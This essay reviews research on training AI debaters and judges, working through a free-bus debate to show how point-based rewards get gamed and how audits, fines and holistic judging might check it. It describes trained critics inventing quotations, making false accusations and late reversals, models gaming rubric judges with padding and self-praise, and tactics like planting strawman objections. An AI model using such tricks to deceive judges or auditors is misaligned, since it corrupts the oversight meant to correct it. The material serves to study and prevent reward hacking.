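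In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and used more bold text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that debate training will normally teach critics to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. They also regret the word limit, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. In the free-bus debate, A needs only a few words to say that a point repeats an earlier one, but B might need several paragraphs to explain the terms of the transport grant.

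The critic, Bob, became worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. He learned to write straw men, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a turn to reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. In a paid debate, whoever made a challenged point should probably have a right of reply too, at least when the judge is weak. Alice's replies are a poor model, however, because she answered Bob with capital letters and accusations.

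Another team working at the same time got a worse result from a similar game. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, that team trained the open model Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make spurious criticisms and the judge became less reliable. In the team's longer debates, the critic called a solution correct, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the results differed partly because the open model could already solve most of the problems, leading the team to limit how much it could reason. Even so, a designer who rewards challenges would be wise not to accept a new one in the last turn.

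Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a different kind of debate in *When Debate Fails*, with even less success. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first then pursues whichever estimate it considers most mistaken. Theory predicts that honest play will do best, but the models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or fell into strategies that conveyed nothing. The experiment started from a model with only one billion parameters, so larger models might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too much on a table of payoffs. A planted point may be worth −1 when both debaters play perfectly, but trained models may play differently.

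### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested critics without training them, using five pairs of models in which a stronger model solved code or logic problems and a weaker one judged the answers. On three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which the judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. On the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

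In the successful pairs, the critic classified answers better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the unsuccessful pairs. Without a critic, one of those judges, the open model gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed. With a critic, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge summarised the criticism when it should have verified it.

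A judge that repeats a critic's accusations without checking them would be dangerous when debaters can lose their pay for a point. If A says that B's point about the grant is unsupported and the judge agrees without checking, B loses its pay for a true and important point. The critic has to know more than the judge for its criticism to be worthwhile, but the judge still has to do its own checking.

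A debater that knows more may also fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained Bob using the answer key. He learned reasonably well to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy. A debater could similarly recognise a planted objection and still fail to get the points for it withdrawn.

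Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on a critic. For paid debate, a designer could add known duplicates and distorted quotations to honest transcripts, then measure how often the critic finds them and how often the judge checks the accusation. This would cost far less than a training run, but it would only show how the models behave before training, and Bob's behavior changed considerably once he had something to gain.

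### Questions of opinion and separate payments

The training experiments used mathematics, where Bob could win by showing that a final answer was wrong. Competition may work less well on questions of opinion. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked groups of leading language models to discuss tasks that included writing a short argumentative essay on a social topic. In some discussions, they told the models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

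On the essays, this threat cut the average factuality score in groups of four from 0.50 to 0.26. The score came from checking the models' claims against web searches, with 1 for a true claim and 0.5 for a partly true one. Exaggeration and alarmist language increased sharply, and the discussions went off topic far more often. Accuracy on factual questions fell less, from 0.24 to 0.20. When an impartial judge commented on the substance of each essay after every round, factuality recovered to 0.36, still well below the 0.50 scored without the threat.

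The models in this study were threatened with removal in a prompt and received no training, and removal is a harsher penalty than losing a few points. But the study is the closest evidence on rivalry over questions without an answer key, and it suggests that difference scoring could encourage some of the false claims that an opponent is supposed to catch.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton could also tolerate more bad behaviour from their critic than a designer of paid debates could. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob's criticism, so he can shout or lie as long as Alice learns to solve problems correctly. But the councillor reads the whole debate. A false accusation that B distorted a point would waste the councillor's time and might be believed, even if such accusations had taught B to write more carefully.

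Paying for each rebuttal would also make nitpicking more profitable. Bob's complaints about wording occasionally won him a vote or two out of eight, but rarely the debate, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. In a paid debate, the judge decides each complaint separately. If A makes ten petty objections to B's wording and the judge accepts three, A earns 3 and may cancel the pay for three sound considerations. Charging 1 for each failed challenge would make this attempt less attractive, because A would lose 7 for the failures and gain 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 from the successes, leaving only 0.5.

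A designer could limit the number of challenges, much as Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited Bob's words, but the limit must account for how many points the other side can make. If B may add ten worthless points and A may challenge only three, B loses 3 on the challenged points and keeps 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 for the rest. B still gains 7.5, even though all three of A's challenges succeed.

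## The case for checking the whole transcript instead of trusting the count

Limits on challenges, penalties for failed ones and deductions for repeats all change how debaters score, but the score is still a count of the judge's separate decisions. A debater can still look for a decision that the designer scored wrongly. Some researchers conclude that no repair to the count will last, so somebody has to read the finished transcript and judge whether it would help the councillor. That judgement can replace the reward for separate points or serve as an audit, a check on a sample of transcripts using a measure that isn't part of the training reward.

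### What a count leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the general argument in mathematical form. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that their pay doesn't measure. A text has *N* qualities, the evaluation scores only *K* of them, and the model divides a fixed amount of effort among all *N*. Let *w* be how much a quality matters to the designer, *r* the reward for it, and *λ* (between 0 and 1) how far the reward drives the model's behaviour. The model then acts as if a scored quality had the weight

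*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*,

and an unscored one only (1 − *λ*)*w*.

Suppose two qualities of a free-bus transcript matter equally: the number of considerations it raises, which the judge counts, and how well it helps the councillor weigh them, which nobody scores. With *w* = 1 for both, *r* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the model does best by spending 80% of its effort on the count and 20% on helping the councillor, whereas the designer would have wanted an even split.

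The direction of the result doesn't depend on these numbers. Any evaluation that misses something, including a human rating, draws effort away from what it misses. But the proof assumes that effort put into one quality doesn't improve the others. A debater that learns how the city pays for its buses may get better at both finding considerations and explaining them, and the loss would then be smaller.

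*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from older work on reward hacking that the gap between measured and true quality widens as training optimizes harder for the measure. It also cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues of the conditions under which a measure cannot be gamed, so it is slightly too strong to say that any count will be gamed. Nobody has shown that a reward for considerations and rebuttals meets those conditions.

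### A training judge and a panel of three

The best measurements come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The company's researchers trained an open model with seven billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model credited.

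For both medicine and science, the researchers trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three even stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92% in both subjects.

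The researchers compared the training judge with the panel every 25 training steps. Their exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous check. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits limits the measure to what the model has learned since the previous check. The measure is cautious because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three panel judges reject it.

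| Subject | Exploitation rate with the weak judge | Exploitation rate with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, almost two-thirds of the new credits were for things that no panel judge could find in the answer. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians and weren't used in training, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

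The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a requirement, and in 34.6% it credited something the answer had only implied. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something related to the requirement but different. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. A debate judge that makes the third kind of mistake might accept "passengers find fares a nuisance" as a rebuttal to the argument about lost fare income, because both are about fares.

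### Why a better judge did not repair the rubric

The strong judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately, but the medical answers still got worse by another standard. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

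The researchers suspect that the problem lies in the content of the rubrics. Criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for what it should avoid carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also nearly tripled in length. If hardly any criteria concern padding, a judge that applies them more accurately will still reward it. The changes in the answers happened together, but the researchers did not test whether shifting the weights would have prevented them.

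Under the free-bus point values, the imbalance is complete, because nothing in a transcript can lower its score.

However, the researchers told the judges without the rubric to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, so some of the disagreement reflects those instructions. A councillor who cared most about completeness might prefer the trained model. The comparison also used models as readers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

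A more balanced rubric may agree better with an overall judgement. On HealthBench, where "avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, judges with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of the questions where both had a preference, compared with 27.8% on the original medical rubrics. The questions also differed, so the balance of the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

A defender of counting could add more penalties, or repair the rubric before training, as in *RubricArmor*. Scale AI's researchers doubt that a list of penalties can ever be complete. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated, irrelevant or subtly false.

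### Letting the whole transcript set the reward

The most direct alternative is to reward the overall verdict on each transcript instead of individual points. Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with a holistic preference reward of this kind, which did nearly as well. In a debate, though, two models write the transcript. If both receive the same overall score, a low score could be due to A's planted objection or B's fragments, and training needs many transcripts to separate their effects.

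Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that a chat model trained on rubrics raised its score by listing irrelevant or redundant content, while its scores on the conciseness criteria fell. They kept the rubric and added an overall score from a separate model that predicts which of two whole answers people would prefer. Much of that score overlapped with the rubric, so adding it directly would have rewarded the same qualities twice. They therefore added only the part of it that the rubric scores didn't already explain.

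Suppose that transcripts earning 12.5 points in the free-bus debate usually get 7 out of 10 from a reader who judges the whole transcript. A 12.5-point transcript that gets only 4 would have a remainder of −3, which would lower its reward. On chat tasks, Xia and colleagues got better answers from combining the two rewards this way than from using either alone or simply adding them. But their chat test used a judge model to compare whole answers, so it may have favoured a reward that also judges whole answers.

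### Five audits of a gamed debate

An audit keeps the point-based reward and checks what it produces. Suppose training on the free-bus point values led to this transcript.

| Debater | Contribution | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Access: poorer residents could travel more | 1.5 |
| A | Car traffic: some drivers would switch to the bus | 1.5 |
| A | One objection is that passengers would forget how to handle money | 1.5 |
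| A | Reply: people would still pay for everything else they buy | 1 |
| B | Fares help to pay for fuel | 1.5 |
| B | Fares help to pay the drivers | 1.5 |
| B | Fares help to pay for maintenance | 1.5 |
| B | Free buses would ruin the city's shoe shops | 1.5 |
| B | Reply on car traffic: many new passengers would otherwise have walked or cycled | 1 |
| **Total** | | **12.5** |

The honest transcript scored 8. This one scores more, although it leaves out crowding and A never addresses the loss of fare income. The next table gives the results a designer would hope to see from five audits, each aimed at a different exploit.

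| Audit | Target | Honest transcript | Gamed transcript | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a point with its rebuttal and ask fresh readers for their view | Strawman seeding | Views change without the lost fares and A's reply | Views stay the same without the objection about money and A's reply | Tried on AI debates with whole speeches, not single points |
| Have a blind judge group the points | Splitting | 4 points in 4 groups | 7 points in 5 groups | Tried on single-model answers, but not as a debate audit |
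| Ask opponents of free buses whether they recognise the objections | Distorted and invented objections | They recognise lost fares and crowding | They don't recognise the objection about money | Proposal |
| Compare the strength of rebutted and unanswered points | Rebuttal farming | A rebuts a strong point | A rebuts a silly point and leaves a strong one | Proposal |
| Look for known strong objections | Padding that displaces them | Lost fares and crowding both appear | Crowding is missing | Tried on single-model answers with separate checklists |

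To test the effect of deleting a point, the audit needs two groups of readers, one for the version with the point and one for the version without it, because a reader who has seen the objection about money can't forget it. The closest trial is by Elasky and colleagues, who gave judges the same AI debates with and without the later speeches. They measured the change in the error rate and counted how many verdicts flipped in each direction. The separate counts matter because if ten readers moved towards free buses and ten moved away, the average wouldn't change.

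This audit is expensive to run with human readers. If each reader only votes for or against free buses and opinion is evenly divided, the designer needs about 390 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. Models cost less but may not be good readers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped Claude Sonnet 4 when its starting view was correct and hurt it when that view was wrong. A model that mostly strengthens its first opinion would be a poor test of whether a point adds anything.

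Deletion also undervalues points that overlap. Suppose the lost fare income lowers support for free buses by 12 percentage points, whether B states it once or in three fragments. Deleting any one fragment changes nothing, because the other two still convey the loss, so all three look worthless. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) offers two remedies for formal networks of arguments. One deletes a set of arguments together. The other uses the Shapley value, which averages an argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could be added. Whichever fragment came first would have the full effect of 12 points and the other two would add nothing, so each would average 4.

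A formula cannot replace the readers, though. Under the common rule that divides an argument's weight by 1 plus the strength of its attackers, A's reply has strength 1, which reduces the objection about money to 1/2. The objection then reduces the case for free buses to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Deleting the objection and reply restores the case to 1. Under the formula, the planted objection therefore still damages A's case after the rebuttal, whereas the audit measures the effect on a reader. That effect shows influence, not accuracy, so the point about the shoe shops could pass because it worried a credulous reader.

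A judge who is blind to who wrote each point and what it earned groups two points together if one good reply would answer both. In the gamed transcript, fuel, drivers and maintenance form one group, so the 7 points fall into 5 groups. That is 1.4 points per group, compared with 1 in the honest transcript.

The judge could also group points that the same replies defeat. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly grouped rubric criteria that a judge tended to credit in the same answers. When criteria were removed at random, each removed criterion still had an average correlation of 41% with its closest match among those left. Removing whole groups cut this to 7%. These figures were calculated on saved judgements, and the training itself used groups based on wording instead.

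In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test, in which someone answers questions while pretending to hold an opposing view, and people who really hold it try to spot the impostor. An auditor could mix the transcript's objections with ones written by real opponents of free buses, then ask other opponents which are genuine. The objection about forgetting how to handle money should stand out as fake.

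Some opponents agree with the letter in the local paper and would recognise its argument, so to catch the weak man the auditor would also have to ask whether that argument is among their main reasons. Opponents may not recognise B's point about the transport grant, because they may never have heard of the condition. The auditor could let them read the explanation and ask whether they would now use the point themselves. They might adopt the point about the grant and still reject the one about shoe shops.

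A rater can score the strength of each opposing point without seeing any replies, and the scores of the points A rebuts can then be compared with the scores of those A leaves unanswered. Suppose the lost fare income gets 8 out of 10, crowding gets 6 and the objection about money gets 1. In the honest transcript, A rebuts the point about lost fares and leaves crowding unanswered, while in the gamed one A rebuts the objection about money and leaves the lost fares unanswered. A single result like this proves little, because A may have had no good reply to the lost fares and may have been right not to invent one. A designer should compare the average gap in scores over many transcripts with the gap before training.

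*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its judge to do both parts of this audit, noting arguments that nobody answered and considering arguments in their strongest form. But the judge uses this information to pick a winner and does not compare the answered points with the rest.

To look for known objections, the auditor keeps a private list of strong points and checks which ones appear. The calculation is the same as for a reference list, but this list is not used in training, so the debaters gain nothing by learning its contents. Scale AI's researchers used HealthBench this way. A designer could also choose debates in which the auditor knows something important that few others do, such as the condition on the transport grant.

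### Why rare fines teach so little

Since careful audits are expensive, a designer might audit 5% of transcripts and fine debaters for what the auditors find. If the auditors detect 60% of planted objections in the transcripts they read, a debater who plants one has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of a fine. Planting and rebutting the objection earns 2.5, so the fine *F* must satisfy

0.03*F* > 2.5,

which means *F* must be above 83. That is more than ten times what the whole honest transcript earns. Taking back the 2.5 as well only lowers the threshold to about 81. If the designer audited every transcript, a fine of just over 4 would be enough.

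Reinforcement learning changes a model only through the scores its own transcripts receive, so a large fine can't deter the model until one of its transcripts has been fined, whereas a person can change their behaviour after just hearing about the fine. Even when a transcript is fined, the usual training method divides out most of the fine's size.

Scale AI's experiments used groups of 16 transcripts. Suppose the model writes 16 about free buses. Eight are honest and score 8. The other eight each contain a planted objection and a reply, and score 10.5. The chance that the auditors catch none of those eight is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. If they catch none, the average score is 9.25 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so each honest transcript gets a training weight of −1 and each one with a planted objection gets +1, for a combined weight of +8.

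Now suppose the auditors catch one planted transcript and fine it 84 points, which reduces its score to −73.5. The average falls to 4 and the standard deviation rises to about 20. The weights become −3.87 for the caught transcript, +0.32 for each of the seven planted ones the auditors missed and +0.20 for each honest one. The combined weight of the planted transcripts is about −1.6 in this case, but averaged over all the possible numbers of catches it is still about +5.9. Training therefore makes planting more likely, even though with a fine of 84 planting slightly lowers a transcript's expected score.

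Raising the fine hardly helps, because a larger fine also increases the standard deviation. In a group of 16, no transcript can have a weight below −√15, or about −3.87. Even with an unlimited fine, the planted transcripts would have an average combined weight of about +5.8. The fine also hides other differences in quality. In the group with a catch, the gap between honest and uncaught planted transcripts shrinks from 2 to 0.12, and any difference between a good reply and a poor one would shrink in the same way.

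The designer could stop dividing by the standard deviation. The average update would then discourage planting, but training would still reward planting almost every time and only occasionally impose an enormous penalty. An honest transcript that an auditor wrongly accused would receive the same penalty. Small, frequent fines work better. If the auditors read all 16 transcripts, catch five of the eight planted objections and fine each 5 points, the honest transcripts have a combined weight of about +1.4 and the planted ones about −1.4.

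### Auditing the training run

The designer can also use the audit to decide when to stop training or change the reward, without punishing individual debaters. The sample then only has to be large enough to show a trend.

Yang, Guo and colleagues used rubrics to compare a cheap training judge with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the same answers to questions from outside the training data. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. A constant bias in a judge could not explain scores that moved in opposite directions, but errors that grew as the model changed could, so the researchers also looked at the answers and found that many had turned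 into templates of repeated headings and lists.

The audit also helped them compare rewards. When they ignored about half of each rubric's criteria, chosen at random at every step, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on the medical questions and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on the science questions. The training judge's scores alone would have shown almost no difference.

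Scale AI's researchers tried a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability of those answers under the same model fell when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising. But the gap tracks quality as the rubric defines it, so it could miss padding that the rubric allows.

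An audit may have to start early. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and recorded when models began to exploit it. Exploitation began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when good answers already contained the rewarded habit. A planted objection in an otherwise good transcript would be such a habit.

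### Auditors with the same weaknesses

An auditor who reads the whole transcript can have the same weaknesses as the judge. One model that Wang and colleagues trained learned to praise itself. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares whole answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge in that test was also biased toward self-praising answers.

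People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies such as the straw man, or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. These devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single device. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six judge models, so the average debate may be less misleading.

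Length affected the judge in Google DeepMind's mathematics debates as well, until the researchers limited how many words the critic could use. Longer debates can make a judge less consistent even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *MADRAG* (2026), which uses debate to mark student essays, a second round of argument sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference marks. Auditors could shorten all transcripts to the same length before reading them, but whoever shortened them would have to decide which points mattered.

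Several auditors are better than one only if they work separately. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) let a panel of judge models discuss their verdicts. In a six-judge version of the panel, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one round. Accuracy barely changed, so the panel lost disagreements that might have signaled a mistake. Most of the effect also appeared when the judges reconsidered without seeing one another's views. A designer should therefore record each auditor's first verdict and look more closely where they disagree.

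The audits also lose their value if their results become part of the reward. Wang and Huang's argument applies to any finite evaluation, and each of the five audits leaves something for debaters to exploit. If debaters earned more for points that changed readers' minds, they would have a reason to make the ruin of the shoe shops sound alarming. If they were rewarded for distinct groups of points, B could attach a different-looking consequence to each fragment of the lost-fares argument. If they were rewarded for naming known objections, they could mention crowding in three words and say nothing more about it.

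Keeping audit results out of the reward only partly protects the audits. If a designer tries twenty sets of point values and keeps the one with the best audit results, that set may have won because its transcripts happened to please the auditors. A second group of auditors, who had no part in choosing the point values, could check for this by reading new transcripts of debates scored with the chosen set.

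## Can a judge count considerations and tell weak ones from strong ones?

Auditors who group points or look for silly objections need the same skills as the judge who sets the pay. They have to see that fuel and wages are two uses of the same lost fares, and that B never predicted bankruptcy. They also have to see that the condition on the transport grant is worth checking even though it is unlikely, and that the ruin of the shoe shops is not worth checking.

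Rewarding each point makes the result depend directly on the judge's decisions about which points are distinct and which are strong. If an opponent is rewarded for challenging points, the judge only has to rule on the challenges, but ruling on whether a point repeats an earlier one still involves counting. Someone judging the whole transcript can get several of these decisions wrong and still prefer the honest transcript to the gamed one. The case for judging whole transcripts is therefore stronger when judges are less reliable on single points.

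### How far people agree on what counts as one point

The closest studied task is key point analysis, which condenses a collection of arguments into a short list of key points and counts how many arguments express each one. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) re-examined ArgKP21, one of three datasets built for the task. They asked annotators to pick the smallest set of key points that kept every distinct idea. The annotators kept only 52.5% of the points, so nearly half were redundant.

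One list gave five reasons for making childhood vaccinations mandatory. The annotators kept two: that vaccination saves lives and that children should not suffer from preventable diseases. They treated the other three (effectiveness, protecting others and stopping the spread of disease) as parts of saving lives. At 1.5 points per new consideration, the original list would earn 7.5 points and the shortened one 3.

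The new annotators judged that only 68.3% of the arguments the dataset's creators had assigned to a key point expressed its reasoning. On one topic, they also reread the arguments that the creators had matched to no key point, and found that about two-thirds of them did fit one. A judge who missed such matches would give novelty rewards for old points.

The language model Qwen3-235B did better without any special tuning. Annotators judged 95.2% of its key points distinct and 85.7% of its assignments correct. But the test covered only three topics, and only one annotator per topic checked the assignments. Writing a tidy list is also easier than sorting out a deliberately padded one.

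Two people can also report similar error rates while disagreeing about where the errors are. In *ArgCMV*, Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025) had two annotators check about 130 online arguments for key points that a model had missed. One found a missed point in 15.7% of the arguments and the other in 17.1%, but Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33. These figures imply that each annotator flagged about 20 arguments, but only about nine were the same.

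This disagreement would matter little in an audit that tracks the rate of padding over many transcripts, because both annotators would report nearly the same rate. But it would make a reward for each point unreliable, because that reward depends on which points the judge credits.

### Cleaning a list of perspectives

Fu and colleagues ran into the counting problem before they could train their models to cover several perspectives. Their data came from about 31,000 social situations, each with a list of perspectives, and more than half of the lists repeated a point. For example, a list might include both a legal and a moral version of the same objection to violating someone's property rights.

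Fu and colleagues first flagged pairs of perspectives with a cosine similarity above 0.65. The model Qwen3-14B then judged each flagged pair three times, and one of the pair was removed if two votes were "same". If a list was then too short, the model wrote new perspectives and people reviewed them. The share of lists without redundancy rose from 48.0% to 90.8%.

The measurement of that improvement is partly circular, because the researchers used a similar combination of program and model to make it. A repetition that the combination missed would have counted as distinct both before and after the cleaning. Better evidence comes from 100 flagged pairs that they labelled by hand. Qwen3-14B matched the labels on 90.5% of the pairs and GPT-4.1 on 93.0%, but the smaller and older Qwen 2.5-7B matched them on only 64.1%. Newer judges would probably do better.

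Even at 90.5% accuracy per pair, the judge sometimes fails to group all the fragments of one consideration. Fuel, wages and maintenance make three pairs, and if errors are independent, the judge gets all three right about 74% of the time. In most of the other cases it contradicts itself, for instance by saying that wages repeat both fuel and maintenance but that fuel and maintenance differ. The designer can merge any points connected by a chain of "same" verdicts, which recovers the correct group about 97% of the time. However, a chain can also merge three separate considerations, for instance by connecting lost fares to future budget cuts, and those cuts to crowding on a reduced service.

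Matching points to a reference list is also harder when there are many points. In another of Fu and colleagues' tests, a model had to match paraphrased perspectives to the originals and scored only if it got every match right. Qwen3-8B scored 94.5% when there were no more paraphrases than originals. With three originals and three to five candidates, which is closer to a padded transcript, it scored 60.0%. The score of the specialised matching program the researchers used in training fell less, from 99.0% to 86.7%.

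### One consideration or twenty

Two readers can count the considerations in the same text differently and both be right, because the number depends on what each reader has to decide. Suppose free travel would overcrowd all twenty of the city's bus routes. For the councillor deciding whether to abolish fares, the crowding is one consideration, which a promise to run more buses would answer. The official who plans the timetable has to decide where the extra buses go and so has twenty considerations, since adding buses to route 9 does not relieve the crowding on route 14.

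Some counts are still better than others. For the councillor, fuel, wages and maintenance are one objection to free buses. Such cases have a correct count once the purpose of counting is fixed.

Other cases stay vague even then. A parking charge would replace the lost fares, but it would answer the worry that a future council might cut a service with no income of its own only if the law reserved the money for buses. Otherwise that council could spend it elsewhere. One careful judge could therefore count the lost fares and the risk of cuts as one consideration, and another could count them as two.

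The list of key points also depends on which arguments someone happened to collect. Shi and Cocarascu drew separate samples of 30 to 50 arguments about government regulation of social media. Two of the samples shared themes such as free expression and harmful content, but one also included platform accountability and platforms' influence on society, while the other included crime prevention and user data protection. Likewise, a city that built its reference list from a batch of residents' letters might reward debaters for different points depending on which batch it used.

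To reward debaters by the point, the designer only needs a count of considerations that works for the purpose at hand. The designer can tell the judge what the councillor has to decide, then check that different judges reach the same count. But training will favour fragments that only vaguely qualify as considerations. A fragment that judges credit half the time still earns 0.75 on average, so debaters have a reason to write more of them. Agreement on ordinary texts therefore overstates how well judges would agree on the transcripts of trained debaters.

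### Necessary sentences and correct sentences

Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders on 40 medical answers before using FORK, which rewards sentences only if they are necessary and correct. They compared each grader's decisions with the majority view of three much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

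| Grader | Is the sentence necessary? | Is it correct? | Which answer is better overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.348 | 0.350 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.447 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.563 | 0.677 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.534 | 0.703 | 0.853 |

The researchers chose the last grader for training. If about half of the sentences are necessary, its correlation of 0.534 means it agrees with the stronger models on roughly 77% of sentences, and a correlation of 0.703 would mean about 85%. Most of the graders were better at judging correctness than necessity, although Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was slightly worse at judging correctness and the smallest grader was poor at both.

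All five graders agreed with the stronger models more on which answer was better overall than on any other question. This supports checking whole transcripts, but the comparison may overstate the case, because an overall preference is easy to get right when one answer is clearly better, and the graders may favor the same kinds of answer as the stronger models.

A grader can also do better with a narrower question, such as which rubric items a sentence addresses, the question used in FORK. To test this, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from the 40 answers, starting with those that FORK had marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they instead started with sentences that the grader had directly judged unnecessary, coverage fell gradually as those sentences were removed.

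A judge of the free-bus debate who can't tell whether a sentence about drivers' wages is necessary may still recognise that it concerns the lost fares. But asking which point a sentence concerns works only with a list of points the answer should cover, so it would not help the judge assess an unlisted point such as the transport grant.

### Rating strength and naming fallacies

Evidence on whether judges can rate an argument's strength is scarcer and less encouraging. In *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests of how language models handle arguments, even the best models had substantial room for improvement in assessing argument quality. Scores for identifying claims that needed improvement ranged from 0.27 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The models also struggled to rate how reasonable an argument was.

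How much people agree depends on what they rate. Shi and Cocarascu's annotators rated the quality of key points and reached a kappa of 0.766, with near misses counted as partial agreement. Those ratings don't measure the strength of the arguments, because a key point can be an excellent summary of a weak argument.

People agreed much less in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of irritating prose by Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026). Two experienced reviewers read uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Each found about one in ten of the uses from 2026 annoying, but they seldom chose the same ones. The missed key points showed the same pattern, with similar totals made up of different items. Strength may be easier to agree on than annoyance, which is a matter of taste.

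Tests of straw man detection usually ask a model to name the fallacy in a passage, with the straw man as one of many options. *ArgBench* reports scores for all types of fallacy combined, which were 0.21 to 0.51 on Logic, a set of mostly textbook-style examples, and only 0.03 to 0.13 on ElecDeb60to20, which comes from American presidential debates. The models were much better at detecting personal attacks, scoring 0.52 to 0.87, probably because an insult can be seen in a single sentence. They included Llama-3.3-70b and Qwen3-32b, so current frontier models may do better.

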